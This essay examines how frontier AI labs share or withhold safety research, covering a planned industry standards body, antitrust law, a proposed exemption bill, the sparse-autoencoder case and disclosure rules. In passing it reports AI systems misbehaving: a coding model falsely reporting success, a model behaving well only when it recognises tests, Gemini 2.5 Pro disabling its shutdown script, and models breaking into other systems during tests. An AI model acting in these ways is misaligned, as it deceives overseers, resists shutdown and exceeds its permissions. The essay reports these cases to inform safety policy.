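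The paper's recommendations are not binding. In May 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally graded some models on their written reasoning, a kind of mistake the paper had warned about. The paper may have helped create an expectation that companies report such mistakes, though OpenAI might have disclosed this one anyway. The researchers shared an argument and a set of priorities. Their employers gave up little, since no company had to reveal how it trains its models.

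### What staff take with them

Alignment knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Carlini moved there from Google DeepMind in 2025. California, where most of the large American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly used such contracts to keep some staff from joining a rival for up to a year.

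Researchers who change companies may use their general skill and experience, but not their former employer's trade secrets. This limit is hard to enforce, because someone who has watched an alignment method fail for six months will probably not suggest it at the next company, even if they never mention the failure. Taking documents is much riskier. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files.

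Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge spreads this way. It probably benefits the companies that hire the most people from rivals, and it does little to help outside researchers.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, announced that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported the idea.

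The companies were discussing a standards body based on a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. It was patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Hassabis wanted an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

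On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarised the tasks in the plan:

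- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

These tasks do not include sharing research. The authority might spread some knowledge indirectly, because a common test has to come with instructions and an incident report may reveal why a safeguard failed. But a company could pass every test and audit while keeping its alignment techniques private.

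The companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 added that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed new rules, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

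Some critics fear that the authority will protect its founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Developers of open-weight models might have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Meta and many of these developers were not expected to be assessed in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Bill Gates objected that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create organisations mainly to answer public concern.

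In late September the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. It had not decided who could join the authority or whether it would run its own tests, which might duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The authority's enforcement powers were also unclear. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave the authority.

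### Why talks between rivals are legally risky

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The government can bring criminal charges in the worst cases. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses.

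A conversation about safety can turn to business without anyone planning it. Suppose an engineer at one lab tells a rival that a new model keeps failing a deception test and will be six weeks late. The rival now knows it can take longer over its own model or keep its prices up for those six weeks. If it does either, a customer's lawyer could present the conversation as evidence of a secret agreement. Labs can reduce this risk by limiting the discussion to the flaw and having a lawyer or a neutral body handle the exchange.

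An agreement to slow down limits competition directly. If three labs agree to release their new models in September instead of March, customers have to use older models for another six months, and each company faces less pressure to improve or cut prices. Safety may be the real reason, but American courts are reluctant to accept it as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, which the society argued would make engineering cheap and dangerous. The court held that a company or profession cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since that is a question for Congress.

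| What two labs do | Legal risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes its own safety research | Very low | There is no agreement between them |
| One warns the other about a jailbreak | Low | The talk may stray into product plans |
| They exchange alignment techniques | Low to moderate | They may stop competing to make reliable models |
| They require a safety test of everyone in the industry | Moderate | Smaller rivals may be unable to afford it |
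| They agree to delay their next models | High | Customers get fewer or older products |

Agreements to share safety technology can raise antitrust problems, as one did for American carmakers. In the 1950s, they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charge. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to avoid competing, so that none would install better equipment before the others. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI labs could share an alignment technique without this problem if each remained free to improve it and to release the improvement at any time.

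The first row of the table matters most for openness. A lab that worries about private talks with a rival can publish its technique instead, and the rival can read it. So competition law may explain why labs don't exchange sensitive findings in private, but it is a poor explanation for why they withhold research they could safely publish.

### How much does the law deter sharing?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of competition law is a central reason labs don't work together more. Company lawyers need time to study each proposed contact, and busy researchers may decide that asking isn't worth the trouble. Its authors developed a proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of the bill described below, so they have an interest in the argument. Labs also have an interest in blaming the law when the real obstacle is rivalry.

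The most specific evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and lets a company copy many of that model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Meserole said that competition law had made Forum members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet discussed ways to stop it, Just Security reported. If lawyers are this careful about a threat that all the members want to stop, they are probably also careful about alignment techniques that affect how well a product sells.

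Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, published guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These included a "safety zone" for joint research when at least three other independent groups could do similar work. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in late 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months.

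#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the first version of this law in 1984 to encourage joint research. It offers two main protections. First, courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, so they cannot condemn it automatically. Second, if the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later sues over the venture can recover only their actual losses, not three times that amount.

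The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, so several labs could use it to form a joint venture to develop a method for detecting deception. They would have to disclose the venture's members and general purpose, which the government publishes, but not its findings. The venture could still be sued. The law doesn't protect companies that exchange information about prices or marketing when the research does not require it, and it would do little to protect an agreement to delay products.

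Just Security argues that the law suits AI security poorly because researchers often need to talk at short notice, without a formal contract. That objection is fair for a jailbreak that attackers are already using, but weaker for alignment research, which often takes months. Labs could write and register a contract for a joint alignment project now.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create an exemption for AI companies. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and nine representatives from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) the same day. The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange information about cyberattacks.

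The Senate bill would let companies exchange information or assistance in good faith about six kinds of risk. These are theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; AI help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; damage to critical infrastructure; loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down; AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these; and weak security that could also lead to them or benefit one of those countries. Companies could also agree to delay training or releasing a model, but only after sending the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned limits.

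"Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so the exemption could cover an alignment technique that keeps a model under human control. But addressing the risk must be the exchange's "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part serving any other purpose. The 5,000 examples that teach a coding model to report failure honestly would also make it a better product, so a lab that shared them would have to persuade a court that this commercial benefit was not a substantial part of the purpose. The recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses, which would be difficult once it had trained the model it sells on the examples. The bill would most clearly protect research with little commercial value, such as a test for whether a model hides its goals.

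A company relying on the exemption would have to prove it had acted in good faith. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an exchange that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. An earlier version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the government more control. It required notice to the FTC as well, and either agency could remove the protection by deciding that the companies were acting in bad faith.

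Both versions would keep the notices about delays secret from the public. Companies could therefore agree to hold back a model because of a serious danger without outside researchers learning what the danger was or that an agreement existed.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Google and the advocacy group Encode AI supported it. Encode AI's co-director, Sunny Gandhi, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

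#### What happened in the defence bill

Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. On 15 September, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report citing a person familiar with the matter, who said the exemption was already in the bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured its inclusion earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The headline uses only the word "sought", so the exemption may have been dropped during those talks. Bloomberg thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year.

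#### Do the companies need it?

Lehane said in September that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. These positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing standards and safety findings, which existing law often allows. A joint slowdown is much harder to defend without new legislation.

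"Moat-digging" means creating barriers that keep competitors out, and the administration's suspicion is understandable. If the leading labs agreed to slow down, they could keep selling their existing models with less fear that one of them would pull ahead. If they also persuaded smaller companies to accept the same limits, nobody could catch up. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". These objections concern limits on development, and they are much weaker against a company that gives its rivals an alignment technique and asks for nothing in return.

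For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of competition experts in November whether companies needed an exemption to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had long used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say which expert gave which answer, so the responses are a sample of opinion and not a survey of the profession.

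Federal guidance would probably be enough to encourage companies to share more safety findings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and they could issue a similar statement about AI. But as Just Security pointed out, a federal statement would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption in 2015 partly for that reason.

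### The European position

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it gives joint research more explicit protection. Since 2023, an EU regulation has automatically exempted many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is at most 25%, as long as all of them get full access to the results. The largest AI labs together might well exceed that share. Their agreement could still be legal, but they would have to show that it produced real benefits, passed a fair share of those benefits on to consumers, restricted competition no more than necessary and left enough competition in the market.

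In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over talks about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the technical cooperation, such as a common design for the pipe through which drivers add the cleaning fluid. It objected to the carmakers' agreement not to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI labs would run a similar risk if they agreed on a limit for how often their models may deceive and promised each other not to go below it.

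## What does unpublished work do to research outside the companies?

Outside safety researchers choose their projects without knowing everything the frontier labs have tried. They may repeat work a lab has already finished, or skip a problem because they assume a lab is solving it. They may adopt a method because they have read about its successes but not its failures. They also run most of their experiments on weaker models than the labs' staff can use.

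The evidence for these effects is uneven. There are estimates of the gap between one company's internal and public models, and careful tests found one popular method less useful than its many papers suggested. But nobody has measured how much outside work repeats unpublished work, or how many problems outsiders neglect by mistake.

### Repeated work

Outside researchers may spend months rediscovering a result that a company has kept private, but they cannot tell how often this happens without a list of the company's unpublished projects.

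*On closed-door AI safety research* lists repeated work as one drawback of secrecy but points out that outside researchers usually publish, so every lab can use what they find.

Repeating an experiment can also check a lab's result, but only if both results become public. Suppose a lab finds that a test for deception fails on its largest model and tells nobody. An outside team then tries the test on a small model, where it works. Readers see only the success, so they have no reason to suspect that the test fails on the larger model.

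Some results spread without publication. A former OpenAI employee told the essayist that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The essayist thought this might help labs near each other but would probably not reach labs in China. Informal sharing also favours outsiders with friends at the labs. A rumour that a method works may ease a researcher's doubts about it, but it rarely includes enough detail to use the method. People probably also gossip less about dull failures.

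When a company publishes a method, outsiders can improve it instead of reinventing it. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A post on the forum LessWrong then described the R-lens, a change that made the readings more faithful in the model's early layers. In October, Anthropic reported that a project in its fellowship programme had built this change into a newer version that worked better than both earlier ones. The company released the code, so others can build on it.

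### Neglected problems

Outsiders can also leave a problem alone because they guess wrongly about a lab's work. For example, an outside team might consider studying whether models hide mistakes from auditors. The study would be worth 10 if no lab had done it, but only 2 as a check on a lab's existing work. The team's other idea is worth 5 in either case.

If the team believes there is an 80% chance that a lab has already done the study, its expected value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. The team chooses the other idea, and if no lab has done the study, nobody does it. If the team had put the chance at 20%, the expected value would have been 8.4, and the team might have repeated a lab's work. A short statement from each lab about what it had done would prevent both mistakes.

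Outsiders may assume that a lab with a large safety staff has covered a subject when its staff have avoided it because they expected trouble in publication review. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and said it influenced which projects people were willing to take on. Outsiders could therefore be leaving embarrassing questions to the people with the most reason to avoid them, though this single anonymous account does not show how often that happens.

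Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' published papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and hallucinations. These figures do not show why the shares were so low. University researchers may have assumed that companies were handling these subjects, and they also lacked the companies' usage records. The companies may have done more work on these subjects than they published.

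On other subjects, outsiders do pursue what companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues, whose data end in March 2025, found that companies had paid less attention to bias in recent years and that university researchers were now almost alone in studying it. Outsiders can test a public chatbot for bias without access to a company's records, so they can take over this work more easily than, say, research on how months of conversation affect a vulnerable user.

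Companies can also tell outsiders where help would be useful. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to find concrete technical work. A list like this would be more useful if it also covered what the company had already tried. In *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, Necula (2026) calls on labs to report routinely on how outsiders' methods perform on the labs' own models.

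### Successes without failures

If 20 teams each evaluate a deception-detection method that does not work, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, one team on average will get a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one team does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Suppose one team succeeds and publishes, while the other 19 move on to new projects. Readers see a method that has passed its only known test. The next table shows how much this can mislead them. It assumes that a reader first gave the method a 50% chance of working, and that a method that works passes the test 80% of the time.

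| What the reader knows | Chance that the method works |
|---|---|
| One team tested it, and it passed | 94% |
| Twenty teams tested it, at least one got a pass, and teams do not report failures | 61% |
| Twenty teams tested it, and it passed once | Almost zero |

Readers of the published paper will believe the first row, although the third is true. The second row shows that they could avoid most of this mistake by knowing how many teams had tried the method, even without seeing the failures.

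The problem in this example can arise even if nobody is dishonest or secretive. University researchers also leave failures and minor findings unpublished. Company secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders may not know that a company tested the method. A lucky success also misleads more people when it comes from a leading company, because researchers cite those companies' papers heavily.

#### The rise of sparse autoencoders

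The history of sparse autoencoders shows how published successes and failures can affect a field. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number may respond to several unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to convert this list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original accurately from it. Researchers hoped that each entry in the longer list would represent one recognisable idea. In an SAE for one of Google's Gemma models, for example, one entry responded to mentions of living rooms.

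According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), two 2023 papers set off a large amount of further research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One came from Anthropic and the other from a group mostly outside the frontier labs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling SAEs to larger models one of its two main goals and released a collection of trained SAEs that anyone could use. Interpretability as a whole grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed DeepMind's Neel Nanda for a podcast. SAEs were not the only reason for that growth.

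Many of the papers measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the original numbers. This accuracy was easy to improve, but it did not show whether the SAE was useful. Kantamneni and colleagues tested usefulness directly, on 113 yes-or-no tasks. One task was to work out from a model's internal activity whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They compared a set of five standard methods with the same set plus SAEs. For each task, they chose the method from each set that did best on one group of examples and then scored it on another group, so that an SAE could not win by luck.

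Under normal conditions this procedure selected an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having SAEs available slightly lowered the average score. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the training text. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger ordinary method for comparison.

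They knew of only two earlier papers in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task, and called this surprisingly few. This could be because failures went unreported or because few fair tests had been run.

#### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results of its own. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguised the request. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used about 20 SAE entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

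The DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still found them useful for some jobs, such as spotting faults in a dataset. The team didn't think the results were a good fit for a paper, so it posted them as informal notes. If the company had allowed only finished papers to be published, other researchers might never have seen the results.

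Because of this disclosure, a student about to spend a year improving SAEs could read where they had failed and either choose another project or try to fix the fault. Readers could also challenge the conclusion. One pointed out that the comparison favoured the linear probe, because the probe had learned from labelled examples of harmful requests while the SAE had to find its entries without labels.

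The episode also supports the view that repetition is useful. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were not enough to justify changing direction, but that several other projects, including the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, had found similar problems. The two projects were not fully independent, because DeepMind's Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, but Kantamneni and Engels led theirs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used SAEs that DeepMind and others had released, so DeepMind's decision to publish its tools helped outsiders find the tools' limits.

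Researchers outside the companies can also underreport useful findings. A commenter on DeepMind's post described experiments from a 2023 training programme for safety researchers, in which linear probes were very good at classification but often relied on accidental patterns in the data. These results appeared only as a single figure in a longer paper, and the commenter regretted not giving them more prominence.

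No one knows how many outsiders stopped working on SAEs after March 2025. Comparing the number of new SAE papers before and after that date would not easily isolate the effect of DeepMind's post, because other negative results appeared at about the same time. But in June 2026, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing SAEs and called them "a valuable tool".

Poor measurements, more than secrecy, led researchers inside and outside the labs to overestimate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In December 2025, DeepMind's team wrote in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made significant mistakes. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make models understandable, because it was measuring how well they reconstructed the model's internal activations. The team could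 see all of its own unpublished results and still took a long time to change course.

One commenter thanked Nanda and suggested that the team's openness about this was unusual: "Most people pivot quietly." If a company abandons a method without saying so, outsiders who follow its publications may keep using it for years.

#### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but it now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. The team wants better tools for inspecting a model's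 internal activity directly.

Anthropic had already released one such tool. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and published the training code and versions for popular open models. Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of SAEs, was by then working at Anthropic.

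Lindsey's announcement is too recent to have had a measurable effect on outside researchers, but it could influence them in opposite ways. Some may move to monitoring because they want companies to use their work soon. Others may see that DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned away from trying to explain networks completely, and take up the problem themselves. Without the announcements, these researchers might have left it to the companies.

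Following the companies could also be a mistake. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap re-examined this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output, instead of only what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

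Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence from an early image model. He found that with ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the final layer were easy to interpret. He calls his argument a working hypothesis. If he is right, much of the field adopted SAEs to solve a problem that was smaller than it looked. He could reopen the question because the original evidence was public.

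### Weaker models

Outsiders can know every published method and still have to test it on a weaker model. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that companies were keeping their most capable models internal. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton used a chart from METR to estimate that Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index between late February and late September 2026.

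The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any earlier period when only a few could. It also covers only one company, and a lead in points doesn't show whether a particular safety finding would hold on the stronger model.

Some findings from small models probably would not hold in larger ones. DeepMind's interpretability team warned that research on very small models can turn out to describe quirks that do not generalise. For example, training documents about AI behaviour had a weaker effect in OpenAI's larger model than in Tice and colleagues' small ones.

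Outsiders may also lack access to a model's internals. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. A customer running the same tests through Anthropic's paid service could have seen the 0% but could not have altered the model's internal activity to uncover the problem.

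Even the same model may run under different conditions inside a company. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that companies often use models internally without the public version's safeguards, and that published tests may not represent how the models are used. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards or monitoring were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. An outsider who studied only the public versions would have been studying a more protected system.

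These limits matter less for some questions. The studies that found SAEs disappointing used models of about 8 or 9 billion parameters. When Anthropic's researchers later worked on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, SAEs again failed to beat a simpler method. That is only one comparison, on a different task, but it suggests that a negative result from a small model can be a useful warning about more capable ones.

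Simple methods can also work on the strongest public models. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the mathematics, the model always complied. An outsider could have tried the new prompt too, but might not have been able to read the full reasoning, because companies often show customers only a summary.

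#### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A company can reveal something about its internal progress without releasing its models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how its pretraining loss had changed over several years. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one:

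loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 60% it is 0.51, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

METR used the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies use more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. Outsiders could not have made this calculation from released models alone, because a chatbot's answers do not reveal the loss of the base model behind it.

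This could help outside researchers decide what to work on. Someone planning a two-year study of current models might choose a method that will still work on much stronger ones, or split the project into shorter studies. Nobody has yet shown that the release changed anyone's plans.

The record measures capabilities, and a model that predicts code better is not necessarily more dangerous or less aligned. It covers one company and one kind of text, and outsiders cannot run the models to check the figures. Even so, OpenAI showed an important trend without releasing its models or disclosing its training methods. A company could publish a similar record for safety, such as how often each internal model deceived its testers, measured the same way each time.

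### Would safety researchers be more useful outside the labs?

On 8 October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. Whether leaving would make their research more useful depends partly on who could use it. A finding made at a lab can improve that lab's models immediately, but other companies may never see it. A researcher who left could publish freely but would have less computing power and weaker models to work with.

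Suppose a year of one person's research is worth 10 to each of five labs. If the researcher stays at one of them, that lab gets 10, and the other four get 10 each only if it publishes the work. If the researcher leaves, all five can use whatever the researcher produces, but the work may go more slowly outside a lab.

| Share of the work that the lab publishes | Value of staying | Productivity needed outside to match it |
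|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 28% |
| 50% | 30 | 60% |
| 90% | 46 | 92% |

Leaving a secretive lab can therefore be worthwhile even if the researcher becomes much less productive, but leaving an open lab rarely is. This calculation optimistically assumes that the other labs would read and use the work. If only two of the four did, the researcher would have to be more productive outside to justify leaving.

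How much a researcher loses by leaving a company also depends on the kind of research. Someone who designs tests for public models or checks published claims might lose little, but a researcher investigating why an unreleased model misbehaved could hardly continue, because the company would keep the model and the records.

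## What have companies promised to publish, and what does the law require?

A rule on openness can require a company to publish a policy, the results of tests on a model, or research that others can use. For the coding model that falsely reported success, the lab's policy might be to test every coding model for this fault and hold back any with a false-report rate above 5%. The test results are the false-report rates, 8% before retraining and 1% after. The research is the training method and the 5,000 examples, and only these would let a rival repeat the fix.

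Nearly all the promises that companies have made, and nearly all the duties that laws now impose on them, concern policies and test results.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to publish reports on all significant new public releases. Each report was to describe the safety tests, as far as the company could responsibly disclose them, along with the model's main limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

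The companies also committed to advancing safety research, including interpretability, and to prioritizing research on societal risks such as bias. They did not commit to publishing any of this research, so a company could have kept the promise without releasing a paper.

The second set of promises came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and four joined later, according to METR. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It also agreed to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics help assess the risks.

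The Seoul text lets a company withhold details of how it carries out its framework if publishing them would increase risk. It can also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only if the harm from revealing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". This test is demanding as written, because it requires a company to weigh its commercial interest against the public's, but the company does the weighing itself and nobody checks the result.

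Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a deadline for publishing the report on a model after its release, or a penalty for failing to publish it.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Anthropic substantially revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. In the previous version, the company promised to publish key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models, without sensitive details. In the new version, 3.0, it also promised a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a risk report explains why the company considers the overall danger from its models acceptable, and it can appear between launches. Anthropic also weakened an earlier promise to hold back a model until its safeguards were ready.

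In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish information "for major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the results for each category of severe risk, the reasons for releasing the model and, if the model has crossed a danger threshold, the safeguards. OpenAI may remove or summarize parts of this information to protect safety or its intellectual property. It also decides which deployments are major, and it made a similar choice when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

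OpenAI has since written a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law. TensorFeed, a technology site, described it as the legally enforceable part of OpenAI's commitments, while the Preparedness Framework still goes further. If that is right, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

Google DeepMind makes the weakest promise of the three in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, serious risk to public safety. The information "may" include test results and plans for reducing the risk. DeepMind may also consider telling other organisations. The clause does not oblige the company to tell the public anything, although DeepMind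 publishes model cards.

None of these clauses requires a company to publish an alignment technique. A company could stop publishing safety papers and still comply with all of them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Brookings, a think tank, described the law as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation. The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

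A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. This requirement turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. The words "comply with" matter most because they let the state penalise a company for breaking rules it wrote for itself. They also give companies a reason to write cautiously, since a promise to "consider" a precaution is much harder to break than a promise to take it.

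Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report lists the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output. According to JD Supra, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent of outside testers' involvement. The company may put all of this information in its system card.

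Other information goes only to officials. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Normally every three months, large developers also send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state exempted these reports from its public records law, so outside researchers cannot use that law to obtain them.

A company may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

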